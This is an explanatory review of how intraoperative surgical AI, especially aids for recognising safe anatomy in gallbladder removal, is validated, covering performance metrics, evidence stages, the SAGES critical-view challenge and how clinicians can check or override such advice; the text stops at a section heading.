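# Validating AI that guides surgeons during an operation, and how clinicians can check its advice

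## What intraoperative AI does and how it is tested

Intraoperative AI is machine-learning software whose output reaches a surgical team during an operation and can change what the team does next. Most of it uses video. In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, including the robot-assisted form, the surgeon operates through small cuts and watches the inside of the body on a screen, so software can analyse the existing camera feed without any extra sensor. Other systems analyse blood-pressure signals, electrical recordings from the heart or microscope images of tissue. For all of these systems, it matters how often the advice is right and whether the clinician can tell when it is wrong.

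### Why an operation is a hard setting for advice

Surgical video is hard for a program to interpret because breathing and pulse move the tissue, instruments pull on it, blood and smoke cloud the view, wet surfaces cause glare, and anatomy varies from patient to patient (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*). The program also has to process the video quickly. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) lists one system for stomach surgery with a delay of 210 milliseconds. On video running at 30 frames a second, its overlay shows where the tissue was about six frames earlier. The delay hardly matters unless the surgeon is moving the tissue, for example by pulling it sideways.

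A surgeon also cannot undo a cut to a duct, whereas a radiologist who doubts a program's reading of a scan can usually look again or ask a colleague. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), says that surgeons have no time to cross-check an AI's advice during an operation. This fits when the output concerns sudden bleeding or the next movement of a robot's needle, but it is too strong as a general rule. A surgeon unsure of the bile ducts, for example, can stop to X-ray them with dye, which takes minutes rather than seconds.

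Bad advice may also go unnoticed during the operation. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that complications have many causes and come to light too late for anyone to act on them. They cite a 2003 analysis of 252 bile duct injuries from gallbladder operations. In 97% of them, the main cause was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct, which drains the liver, for the cystic duct, which drains only the gallbladder. Faulty technique explained the other 3%. A second reading of the image might have helped these surgeons, but an image that fools the surgeon might also fool the program, and the two would then agree on the wrong structure.

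### Five kinds of output

Systems differ in what they show the team, and this determines how far anyone can check the output by eye. Some mark anatomy by colouring a ureter, nerve or blood vessel on the live image, so the surgeon can compare the coloured shape with the tissue beneath. Engineers call this pixel-by-pixel marking "segmentation".

Other systems are classifiers that label the step the operation has reached, the type of a tumour sample, or whether the surgeon has exposed enough anatomy to cut safely. In gallbladder removal, that last label depends on three conditions known together as the critical view of safety. The output is a word or a tick, and the surgeon has to work out what in the image might have produced it.

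Predictions are harder to check because there is nothing visible to compare them with yet. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* (Ahmed, Othman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns of low blood pressure before it happens. If the anaesthetist treats the patient and blood pressure does not fall, nobody can tell whether the treatment prevented the drop or the alarm was false.

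A system may also propose a target or a plan, such as which spots in the heart a cardiologist should destroy to stop an irregular rhythm. Several plans may be defensible, and the result may take months to show. Finally, some systems carry out surgical steps themselves. Ahmed and colleagues include a robot that in 2016 stitched pig bowel outside the body about as precisely as expert surgeons, with about as good a seal. Robots vary in how much they do between human commands, but the clinician checks any of them by watching its movements and stopping them in time if necessary.

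### Understanding, contesting and overriding

A clinician can understand, contest or override an output, and each has its own requirements. To understand the output, the clinician needs to know what it refers to, how confident the system is and what sort of patients its developers tested it on. To contest it, the clinician also needs access to the grounds for the output, knowledge of where the system tends to fail, and evidence that does not depend on the system. To override the output, meaning to reject, stop or replace it, the clinician needs a working control, the authority to use it and enough time.

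A surgeon may be able to switch off an overlay with one tap but have no reason to think it is wrong, in which case the switch offers no protection. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026) argue in *From scanner to scalpel* that hospitals should not assume the ability to override a recommendation is an adequate safeguard by itself, and that systems should actively support clinicians in challenging it. They suggest that, where feasible, clinicians form their own judgement before they see the system's output. This works for a tissue sample, but it is hard to see how it would work for an overlay that runs continuously.

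Explanations and confidence scores do not reliably solve the problem either. Saini and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated score or an oversimplified rationale can increase unwarranted trust in the system. Like Buchanan and colleagues, they want studies to record how often clinicians override or dismiss an output. This rate is useful, but a low one could mean either that the system is very good or that users have stopped checking it.

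Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also counts failing to act because no alert came as automation bias. A surgeon who keeps dissecting because the screen has shown no warning is following the machine as much as one who cuts where it points. The review argues that time pressure and precise-looking numbers make the problem worse in surgery.

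The clearest measurement of how wrong AI advice affects clinicians comes from outside the operating theatre. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

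The experimenters made up the suggestions and chose the error rate of 12 in 40, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product. The readers were also not surgeons. However, they had a still image and the skill to read it, which in some ways made errors easier to catch than they would be for a surgeon in the middle of a dissection.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a system watches 1,000 operations for a dangerous event that occurs in 10 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of real events that it flags, is 90%. So is its specificity, the share of uneventful operations in which it stays silent. (Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall".)

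| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (or "precision") is the probability that an alarm is real. Here it is 9 out of 108, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The system's headline scores are good, but the event is so rare that even a small error rate among the 990 uneventful operations produces 99 false alarms, compared with nine true ones. If half the operations in the test set contained the event, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 90%. A developer who reports only that number will mislead hospitals that buy the product.

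Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is no better a measure. A system that never raises an alarm scores 99%, while the system above scores only 90%.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If each of the 108 alarms were labeled "90% likely", the system would be badly calibrated, because only 8% of them are real. A label of "8% likely" would be accurate, and a surgeon about to do something irreversible might still choose to pause for it.

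How to trade missed events against false alarms is a clinical question. Guzman and colleagues compare two devices for detecting melanoma, one with 90% sensitivity and specificity and the other with 96% sensitivity but only 30% specificity. They prefer the second, since a missed melanoma can kill. A device with those figures would be a poor choice in the 1,000 operations above, because it would catch between 9 and 10 events instead of 9 but raise 693 false alarms instead of 99. A false alarm in a clinic leads to a biopsy, whereas one in theatre interrupts an operation, and after enough interruptions the team will probably ignore the alarms.

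For segmentation, the usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the program's region and the expert's region, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). If each region covers 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the score is 1,800 / 2,000, or 0.9. The score doesn't show where the 100 unshared pixels in each region lie. They could form a thin, harmless fringe around a ureter, or include a missing stretch of it where the surgeon is about to cut. Buchanan and colleagues therefore also want a boundary measure, such as the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other.

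All of these scores depend on a reference standard, the judgement or measurement treated as the right answer. For anatomy on video this is usually surgeons' opinion, but Buchanan and colleagues found that expert surgeons often agreed poorly with one another, even within a single study. They suggest that systems will probably need to agree with expert consensus more than 90% of the time before surgeons trust them. As the example shows, such a figure means little unless one also knows how common the event is.

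### The ladder of evidence

New drugs go through a fixed series of trials. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons why this is hard to do in surgery: results depend on the operator's skill and experience, inventors keep changing the technique in its early life, and surgeons and patients often have preferences too strong to accept random assignment to a treatment. A group of surgeons and methodologists first published the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study) in 2009 as an alternative to the drug pathway. Stage 0, added in a 2019 update, is preclinical work, and stage 1 is the first use in a human. In stage 2a a small group refines the technique, in stage 2b several centres try it out, stage 3 compares it with standard treatment, and stage 4 follows it over the long term. The table matches the usual kinds of study for intraoperative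 AI to these stages.

| Kind of study | IDEAL stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on recorded cases | 0 | Agreement with the reference standard on familiar material | Performance at other hospitals |
| External validation | 0 | Whether accuracy survives at hospitals that supplied no training data | Speed and stability in theatre |
| Silent running in theatre | 0, or 2a in some versions | Accuracy, delays and breakdowns on live cases | How surgeons respond to the output |
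| Simulator study with surgeons | 0 | How surgeons respond to good and bad advice | Whether they respond the same way with a patient |
| First patients | 1 to 2b | Early safety, usability, reasons for disagreement | Benefit to patients |
| Randomised trial | 3 | Whether patients do better than without the system | Rare harms, and the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | 4 | Rare harms and declining performance | Cause, unless there is a comparison group |

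Even tests on recorded video, the most basic kind, can overstate how well a program works. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so if a developer shuffles frames before splitting them into training and test sets, near-identical images of the same patient end up in both. Carstens and colleagues found that 29.8% of the 188 studies in their review had split their data by frame. Scores from these studies may partly reflect the program having been trained on the same patients.

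In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system works on live cases but the surgeon does not see its output, so bad advice can do no harm. Silent running can still change how surgeons behave. In one study of 40 gallbladder operations that Buchanan and colleagues describe, surgeons reached the safe view more often than before even though they could not see the output, probably because they knew someone was measuring how often they reached it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that improvement to the AI.

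In a simulator, researchers can deliberately give surgeons wrong advice and count how many follow it, which no ethics committee would permit with patients. Simulators are therefore the natural place to measure automation bias.

The DECIDE-AI guideline covers how to report studies of an AI system's first use on patients, when the decisions it supports affect their care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed its 27 items through a consensus process with 151 experts and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Researchers who follow it report errors and malfunctions, how users learned the system, and when and why users departed from its recommendations. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that these early studies are usually too small to establish benefit. They also left out interpretability and users' trust because the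 field has no accepted way to measure either. A study can therefore satisfy every item without establishing whether surgeons understood the advice. Following the guideline also doesn't prove that a study was done well, because the items cover only what is reported.

A randomised trial can show whether the AI improves patients' outcomes, but it is poor at detecting rare harm. If none of the 300 patients in the AI arm has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A trial also tests one fixed version of the software, while manufacturers issue updates and performance can drift as patients, equipment and surgical technique change. The IDEAL Collaboration therefore called for continuous evaluation of robots that contain AI in *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024).

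A reader cannot tell from the label "stage 2a" alone whether anyone has used a system on a patient. Stage 2a involves patients in the original framework, but in the version for AI that Saini and colleagues propose, it often uses recorded data, followed by a silent study where feasible. They have a good reason for the change, since developers can train an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use.

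### How far up the ladder the field has got

Buchanan and colleagues reviewed 113 studies of computer vision in keyhole and robotic general surgery, published between June 2015 and June 2025. Thirteen of them, or 12%, ran a system in real time in the operating theatre. Many more describe software fast enough for theatre, but speed is much easier to show than real-time use during an operation. The thirteen studies were small, with one to 51 operations each among those that reported a number, and several took only selected patients, such as those having planned surgery. In five, the surgeons could not see the output, so at most eight could have shown anything about how a surgeon uses the advice.

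External validation was just as scarce, at 12%, and only 28% of the studies gave any figure for delay. The studies used 41 different performance measures between them, so comparing systems is often impossible. Buchanan and colleagues place this literature at IDEAL stages 1 and 2a. That seems generous, because 100 of the 113 studies (88%) were purely retrospective, and such preclinical work belongs to stage 0.

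These percentages are approximate, because only one reviewer screened the titles and 75 of the 113 studies came from reference lists and citations rather than the database search. However, Carstens and colleagues found similar figures for abdominal surgery in a separate search. Of their 188 studies, 10.1% used external data and 5.9% tested a system during real operations, on between one and 40 patients. The two reviews cover much of the same literature, so their agreement helps confirm the counts more than it adds independent evidence. Both searches ended in the first half of 2025, so they miss newer trials.

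Eleven of the thirteen real-time studies appeared in 2023 or later, when DECIDE-AI was already available. One of them cited it.

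## Gallbladder surgery: recognising safe anatomy before cutting

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which drains it, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The cystic duct is a side branch that joins the common hepatic duct coming down from the liver, and below the junction the main duct continues to the gut as the common bile duct. A surgeon who cuts or burns one of the main ducts by mistake causes a bile duct injury, which can lead to infection, scarring, repeated operations and sometimes death. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injuries at 0.15% to 0.36% of operations, and all injuries, including milder ones and bile leaks, at 0.4% to 1.5%.

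### How a competent surgeon cuts the wrong duct

*Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) attributes 97% of 252 injuries to a visual illusion. In the most common type, which made up 61% of the cases, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct, believing it was the cystic duct. Tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct, so the common duct seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. Careful dissection then strengthened the illusion, because the freed duct moved whenever the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder.

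In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting a problem. Only 15 surgeons noticed early enough to limit the damage. Yet in all 13 videotapes of the most common type of injury, a viewer could follow the supposed cystic duct down behind the duodenum, where a cystic duct doesn't go. A program that detected such clues might have helped.

Routine X-rays of the ducts during the operation, an independent check, helped less than one would expect. Sixty of the patients had one, and 43 of the images showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of those correctly. When surgeons ordered the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases.

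The 97% figure depends partly on how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They included cases where a surgeon mistook one duct for another, but also cases where a surgeon damaged an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. Their patients had also come to them by referral, and they had no comparison group of uninjured patients. But the tapes show surgeons cleanly dissecting the wrong duct and then cutting it, which is hard to explain as clumsiness.

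### The critical view and how often surgeons reach it

The critical view of safety (CVS), which Steven Strasberg and colleagues proposed in 1995, is meant to break the illusion before the first clip goes on. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, state its three criteria, all of which the surgeon must meet:

1. Two, and only two, tubular structures enter the gallbladder.
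2. The hepatocystic triangle, the space between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
3. The lower third of the gallbladder is detached from the liver bed.

A surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct should have trouble meeting all three criteria of the critical view of safety, since clearing the hepatocystic triangle tends to expose the common hepatic duct as an extra tube. Alapatt and colleagues misread Way and colleagues when they write that the view prevents over 97% of major injuries if surgeons perform it properly. The 97% is the share of injuries in Way's study that began with an illusion. That study included only injured patients, so it cannot show how many injuries the view prevents.

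Surgeons often record that they reached the critical view of safety (CVS) when they haven't. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared the written notes of 279 consecutive operations in Tel Aviv with the videos. The notes recorded the view in 92.5% of operations, while a panel of three expert surgeons found it in 74.2%. In 59 of the 72 operations where the panel judged the view incomplete, the surgeon had written that it was complete. Some of these entries may reflect habit more than belief, because note templates tend to be worded as if the view was reached. An earlier comparison by Nijssen and colleagues found a wider gap, with 72% in the notes and 35.2% on video.

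### Maps of where to cut

Developers have built two main kinds of aid. One colours the live image to show where dissection is safe. The best known of these is GoNoGoNet, which Amin Madani and colleagues published in 2022. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) describes its "Go" zone as the part of the triangle nearest the gallbladder's lower edge, and its "No-Go" zone as the deeper part, together with the tissue around the main ducts and the entrance to the liver. Some tissue in between belongs to neither zone. Expert surgeons drew the zones on still frames, so the program reproduces their opinion about where to cut and does not locate ducts hidden under the surface.

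In development, GoNoGoNet reached a Dice score of 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone. On 25 further videos, scored against other experts' annotations, these fell to 0.58 and 0.80, and the program found only 52% of the area the experts considered safe. Its accuracy was still 92%, because most of the image is background that any program gets right. A 2024 successor found 75% of the safe area, but its precision was 53%, meaning that nearly half of what it marked as safe lay outside the experts' safe zone, though not necessarily in the dangerous one.

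Researchers have also run GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations that ended in a bile duct injury and 11 that did not. Surgeons in the injury group worked outside the Go zone more often. But Cosma and colleagues point out that the movements that caused the injuries occurred in all the zones, including the Go zone.

In October 2026, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues reported a more serious problem in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. They suspected that the maps were partly following the surgeon's instruments. Experienced surgeons mostly work in safe places and point the light there, so a program can learn to mark tissue as safe because it is brightly lit and close to an instrument. To test this, they picked pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the tissue had hardly changed. A program that relied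 on the tissue would colour both frames alike. The overlap between the two maps averaged 0.87, and in the worst of 23 clips it was 0.67. When they simulated extra light on the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels originally marked dangerous were marked safe.

They reduced both effects by pasting pictures of instruments at random places in the training images and by varying the lighting. The worst overlap rose to 0.77, and the share of dangerous pixels that turned safe fell to 1.5%. Scores on the ordinary test set barely moved, because the test videos contain the same shortcut as the training videos. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the fault. It is especially dangerous for a surgeon under the illusion that Way and colleagues describe, because the instrument is already on the wrong duct and the map may turn green around it. Protserov and colleagues have not yet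 tested their programs on video from less experienced surgeons, where they expect the effect to matter most.

Trainees seem to follow such maps. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, showed ten trainees short video clips and asked whether a marked incision point was safe. They answered 58% correctly on the plain video and 90% with an overlay of the danger area. The gain is large, but the overlay showed roughly the same boundary that defined the right answer. The experiment shows that trainees can read a correct map, but it did not test how they respond to a wrong one.

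### Classifiers of the critical view

The other kind of aid checks whether the surgeon has met the three criteria. It works later than a map, once most of the dissection is done. The hospital in Dayan and colleagues' study routinely uses one, from the company Theator, to analyse recordings. The expert panel agreed with the software in 144 of the 154 operations where it classified the view as complete, but in only 62 of the 125 where it classified the view as incomplete.

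If the software performed this way during live operations, about half of its warnings would be false. That may be tolerable, since a false warning mostly leads to a longer operation and further dissection. The ten false all-clears matter more because that kind of error could lead to a duct injury. How strict to make the software is a separate choice, and it is hard because experts disagree about individual videos.

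### The SAGES challenge

Until recently, each group tested its classifier on its own videos, with its own raters. The surgeons' society SAGES therefore organised a public competition, which Alapatt and colleagues report. Surgeons donated 1,419 videos, and the organisers kept 1,000, from 54 institutions in 24 countries. From each they took the 90 seconds before the surgeon clipped the cystic duct or artery. Twenty experts who had passed an entrance test rated the clips, with three assigned to each clip. They judged each criterion in one frame every five seconds and said how confident they were. Thirteen teams trained programs on 700 of the clips and submitted them for testing on the other 300, which the teams never saw. The programs could use only past and present frames, as they would have to during an operation.

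The organisers scored performance, calibration and robustness. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is higher when a program ranks the frames that meet a criterion above those that don't; 100 is perfect. They measured calibration by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the program's stated probability and a target based on the raters' votes. A confident yes counts as 1, a confident no as 0, and either moves towards 0.5 as the rater's confidence falls. A lower Brier score is better. To measure robustness, they recalculated performance on ten subsets of the test clips, grouped by factors such as country, camera maker and use of a robot, and took the second-lowest score.

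| | Existing program | Best entry | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (higher is better) | 59.05 | 69.09 | 17% better |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.124 | 0.022 | 82% lower |
| Robustness (higher is better) | 50.62 | 59.06 | 17% better |

A different team won each row. The gain in calibration, which looks the most impressive, is the easiest to overrate. The target was the experts' own doubt, so a good score means that the program is uncertain where experts are, not that its confidence matches how often it is right. The measure also rewards hedged predictions. One team scored 16 for performance, about the same as guessing, but had a calibration error of 0.043, far better than the existing program's. The winner on performance came ninth of the thirteen teams on calibration.

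Performance was weakest on the first criterion, the two tubular structures, where no team scored above 60, compared with a best score of 85 on the cleared triangle. This weakness matters because counting the tubes is the criterion closest to the error that injures patients. The leading programs agreed with the majority verdict on the first criterion in about 90% of frames. However, experts considered that criterion met in only about 12% of frames, so a program that always answered "not met" would agree with the majority verdict in about 88%.

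Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best programs are approaching expert level, but they compare the programs with a hypothetical expert who takes the minority side in every disagreement, which no real surgeon does. SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the winner, Theator, reached about 96% concordance with the experts. In the scientific paper, Theator's program matched the majority on all three criteria together in 75.6% of frames, and on individual criteria in 88% to 92%.

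### Studies during real operations

The J-SUMMIT group in Japan has shown surgeons an overlay marking four landmarks, including the cystic duct and the common bile duct, during live operations on 10 patients in one study and 20 in another. For the first study, Corallino and colleagues report an F1 score (equivalent to the Dice score) of 0.72 for the common bile duct and 0.49 for the cystic duct. In the second, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20. Surgeons who reviewed the second study nevertheless rated the system's contribution to preventing injury at 3.7 out of 4. That rating is plausible, since a loosely placed box may still point a surgeon to the right area, but it is an opinion. Nobody measured whether the system prevented injuries, and the published outcomes don't include any change in what the operating surgeons did.

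In a study outside the theatre, *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (2023), the same group, Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, asked four beginners and four experts to mark landmarks on recorded images before and after seeing the overlay. The participants changed 27% of their marks. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes safer, but not the other 30%, which made up about 8% of all the marks.

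Pietro Mascagni and colleagues published an early clinical evaluation of real-time assistance in 2024. It is probably the study that Cosma and colleagues describe under the name SurgFlow, in which software processed a second video feed from three operations. If so, the surgeons did not see the software's output, and the study could show only that the system ran. Alapatt and colleagues cite the evaluation as an example of real-time feedback during surgery, which would then overstate what was tested.

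Two other groups each tested a CVS classifier live in 40 planned operations. In one study, the software found the view complete every time, and three surgeons who did not know its result agreed every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always answered "complete" would have scored the same. The other study is more informative. Its classifier, trained on 700 videos, agreed with surgeons in 33 of the 34 operations in which they reported the view and all six in which they did not. That gives a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%, but with only six negative cases the true specificity could be as low as 54%. The classifier was also judged against surgeons' reports, which were too favourable in Tel Aviv. Cosma and colleagues give figures for agreement in both studies but none for changed decisions.

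The clearest changes in behaviour come from software that surgeons consult after operating. In a quality programme that Dayan and colleagues describe, adoption of the critical view of safety rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months. The software analysed recordings, so it gave surgeons no advice while they were cutting. The programme also compared results only before and after, so the measuring itself may account for part of the rise.

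*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is a randomised trial of AI-supported coaching with 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals. Corallino and colleagues report that CVS achievement rose from 11% to 78%, which in a group of nine surgeons would be an increase from one to seven. The trial is good evidence for coaching, but it doesn't show whether a surgeon should trust an overlay.

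### Why nobody has shown fewer injuries

Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and graded 39 reports by the furthest stage each had reached. Twenty-four were offline experiments or tests on the developers' own data. Eight had tested a system on later patients, at other hospitals or at several centres, and six had run one prospectively in theatre. One followed a system, SurgSmart, after deployment, and found that its use at three hospitals was associated with better CVS scores for 15 of 18 surgeons. None of the 39 showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Some of the reports also overlap, because several research groups published multiple papers on the same system or videos.

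The two J-SUMMIT studies, the three SurgFlow cases and the two 40-case studies were too small to show a reduction in injuries. Together they cover 113 operations, and an injury rate of 0.3% would produce only about 0.34 injuries in that many operations without AI.

Suppose that a system halves the rate, from 0.3% to 0.15%, and that a trial is to have an 80% chance of detecting this (its power) at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of patients needed in each arm is

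n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.003 and p₂ = 0.0015, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.004489 / 0.00000225, or about 15,660 patients per arm and 31,300 in all. The result would depend on about 47 injuries in one arm and 23 in the other. The table applies the same formula to other targets.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients per arm |
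|---|---|---|---|
| Major injury, halved | 0.3% | 0.15% | 15,660 |
| Major injury, cut by a quarter | 0.3% | 0.225% | 73,100 |
| Any injury or bile leak, halved | 1.5% | 0.75% | 3,100 |
| CVS reached, on video | 40% | 60% | 95 |

These are minimum figures. A hospital would probably give the system to some surgeons and not others, and patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. With 50 patients per surgeon and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their results, the sample size in the first row grows by half, to about 23,300 per arm.

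A trial of 46,600 patients would be large but feasible. Surgeons in Japan performed 118,825 keyhole gallbladder removals in 2023, according to Sonoda and colleagues, so a national trial there would need about two-fifths of one year's total. Cosma and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals, or introducing the system at one hospital after another in random order, and counting injuries through existing registries.

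### What to measure in the meantime

Researchers prefer to count how often surgeons reach the critical view because, as the last row of the table shows, a trial with 190 patients could answer that question in months. Reaching the view also matters because it is the step designed to prevent the most common mistake. But it cannot serve as a measure of all injuries. In 22% of the cases that Way and colleagues analysed, the surgeon damaged the side of the common hepatic duct by dissecting too close to it. That can happen while the surgeon is still working towards the view, before there is one for a classifier to confirm.

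If the outcome is the critical view of safety, surgeons who don't know which operations used AI should score it from video. If the AI system scored it instead, the results could improve just because surgeons had learned to produce the picture the system recognises. Bile leaks matter more directly to patients than the view does and are more common than major injuries, but many aren't caused by mistaking one duct for another.

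Surgeons' decisions may be the most informative measure, because they show whether the advice had any effect. A study could record whether a surgeon who received a warning stopped, exposed more tissue, X-rayed the ducts, called a colleague or switched from the standard operation to a safer one. That last choice, which surgeons call a bailout, might mean leaving part of the gallbladder behind or opening the abdomen. More bailouts could reflect better judgement or needless alarm, so someone would have to review each case.

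The choice of patients can make a system look better than it is, whichever measure is used. The first J-SUMMIT study left out patients with heavy inflammation, scarring or bleeding. Sonoda and colleagues left out moderate and severe inflammation, and both 40-case studies used planned operations. The SAGES organisers excluded every bailout, so the challenge did not test whether programs could recognise when a surgeon should abandon the standard procedure.

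Easy cases help a classifier in two ways. The anatomy is clearer, for one. In Dayan and colleagues' study, the software's ability to tell whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle scored 0.96 in mild disease and 0.66 in severe disease, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. (The software itself had graded the severity, so the split is only approximate.)

A "complete" verdict is also more likely to be right in easy cases, because the view really is complete more often. The Tel Aviv software had an overall sensitivity of 69.6% and specificity of 86.1%. At those values, about 97% of its "complete" verdicts would be right if surgeons reached the view in 85% of operations, the rate surgeons reported in the second 40-case study. If they reached it in 35.2%, as in Nijssen and colleagues' videos, 73% would be right. Both figures assume the software is equally accurate on easy and hard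 cases, but the severity scores suggest it is less accurate on hard ones.

Adding inflamed gallbladders to the test sets would fix only part of this. On the tapes of the most common injury, Way and colleagues saw no extensive inflammation or impacted stones masking the anatomy, and many of the surgeons in their series described the operation as routine. Developers also need recordings in which the anatomy looks easy but the surgeon gets it wrong. The 11 injury videos used with GoNoGoNet are a start, but a program trained and tested almost entirely on correct dissections has had little chance to learn to recognise mistakes that look correct.

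## Gallbladder surgery: setting the threshold when experts disagree

Before a program that scores the critical view of safety can advise a surgeon, its developer must choose the score at which it reports the view as complete. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) examine that choice in *When accuracy hides risk*, using the 1,000 videos of the SAGES challenge. Just before the surgeon applies the first clip, their system either confirms the view or asks the surgeon to verify it. A false confirmation is more dangerous than an unnecessary request to verify, so the threshold has to keep false confirmations rare.

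### From a score to a verdict

Once a second, the program estimates the probability that the surgeon has met each of the three criteria and multiplies the three probabilities. It then takes the lowest result from the last three seconds, so that a single high result cannot trigger a confirmation. If this value reaches the threshold at any point in the 90 seconds before the clip, the program confirms the view.

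The standard way to set the threshold is conformal calibration. The developer takes videos that experts judged insufficient and scores them with a version of the program that did not train on them. To limit false confirmations to 10%, about a tenth of these scores should lie above the threshold. With the 495 insufficient videos in the training set, the threshold is the 447th lowest score, which leaves 48 above it.

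If a new insufficient video comes from the same source as those 495, its score is equally likely to land in any of 496 positions in the ranking, 49 of which are above the threshold. The chance of a false confirmation is therefore 49/496, or 9.9%. This holds however accurate the program is, though an inaccurate one will confirm few of the complete dissections.

The guarantee applies to insufficient videos as a whole, so a program can satisfy it by wrongly confirming 10% of every kind of insufficient video, or by doing well on most kinds and badly on one.

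### Disputed videos

A video counts as sufficient if a majority of its three expert raters marked each criterion as met. In 135 of the 495 insufficient training videos (27%), one of the three experts had passed the video on all three criteria. Xiang and colleagues call these videos "disputed" and the other 360 "clear". When they set the threshold during development for an average false confirmation rate of 10%, their main program falsely confirmed 20.7% of the disputed videos and 5.8% of the clear ones.

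A more accurate program can have a larger gap. Three experts drawn at random from a pool of 20 could form any of 1,140 panels.

| Experts who would pass the video | Panels that fail it | Of those, panels with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 1,040 | 480 (46%) |
| 14 of 20 | 230 | 210 (91%) |

Among the videos a panel fails, those that more experts would pass are more likely to have split the panel. If the threshold is set so that a program falsely confirms 10% of insufficient videos, a program with no skill will falsely confirm 10% of the disputed videos and 10% of the clear ones, because its scores are random. A skilled program gives higher scores to videos that more experts would pass, so most of its false confirmations fall on disputed videos, although the overall rate is still 10%.

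Xiang and colleagues prove that this holds in the extreme case when panels are random. Among all rules with the same average error rate, a threshold based on perfect knowledge of how many experts would pass each video confirms the largest number of sufficient videos and also the largest number of disputed ones. In a model fitted to the challenge votes, this threshold confirms 87% of sufficient videos, 30% of disputed ones and 2% of clear ones.

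They also prove that false confirmations of disputed videos never fall as a program becomes less noisy, but the proof covers only programs that are noisier or cleaner versions of one another, and real programs differ in other ways. Across 11 versions of their own program, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the final test, the less accurate of two programs confirmed more disputed videos. The data support the claim that errors concentrate in disputed videos better than the claim that this concentration grows with accuracy.

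One objection is that in these cases the program may be right and the panel wrong. A video that 14 of 20 experts would pass counts as insufficient only because of which experts happened to be on the panel. Xiang and colleagues answer that anyone auditing a confirmation would use an independent panel as the standard. They also estimate that 56% of the disputed videos confirmed by a program about as accurate as theirs would fail a vote of the whole pool, compared with 23% for a perfect program. Both estimates depend on the fitted model, because three votes per video are too few to show how the whole pool would vote. If these estimates are roughly right, the worry is justified for present programs, but calling a near-perfect program "less safe" is misleading because most experts would agree with most of its disputed confirmations.

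### The certified rule

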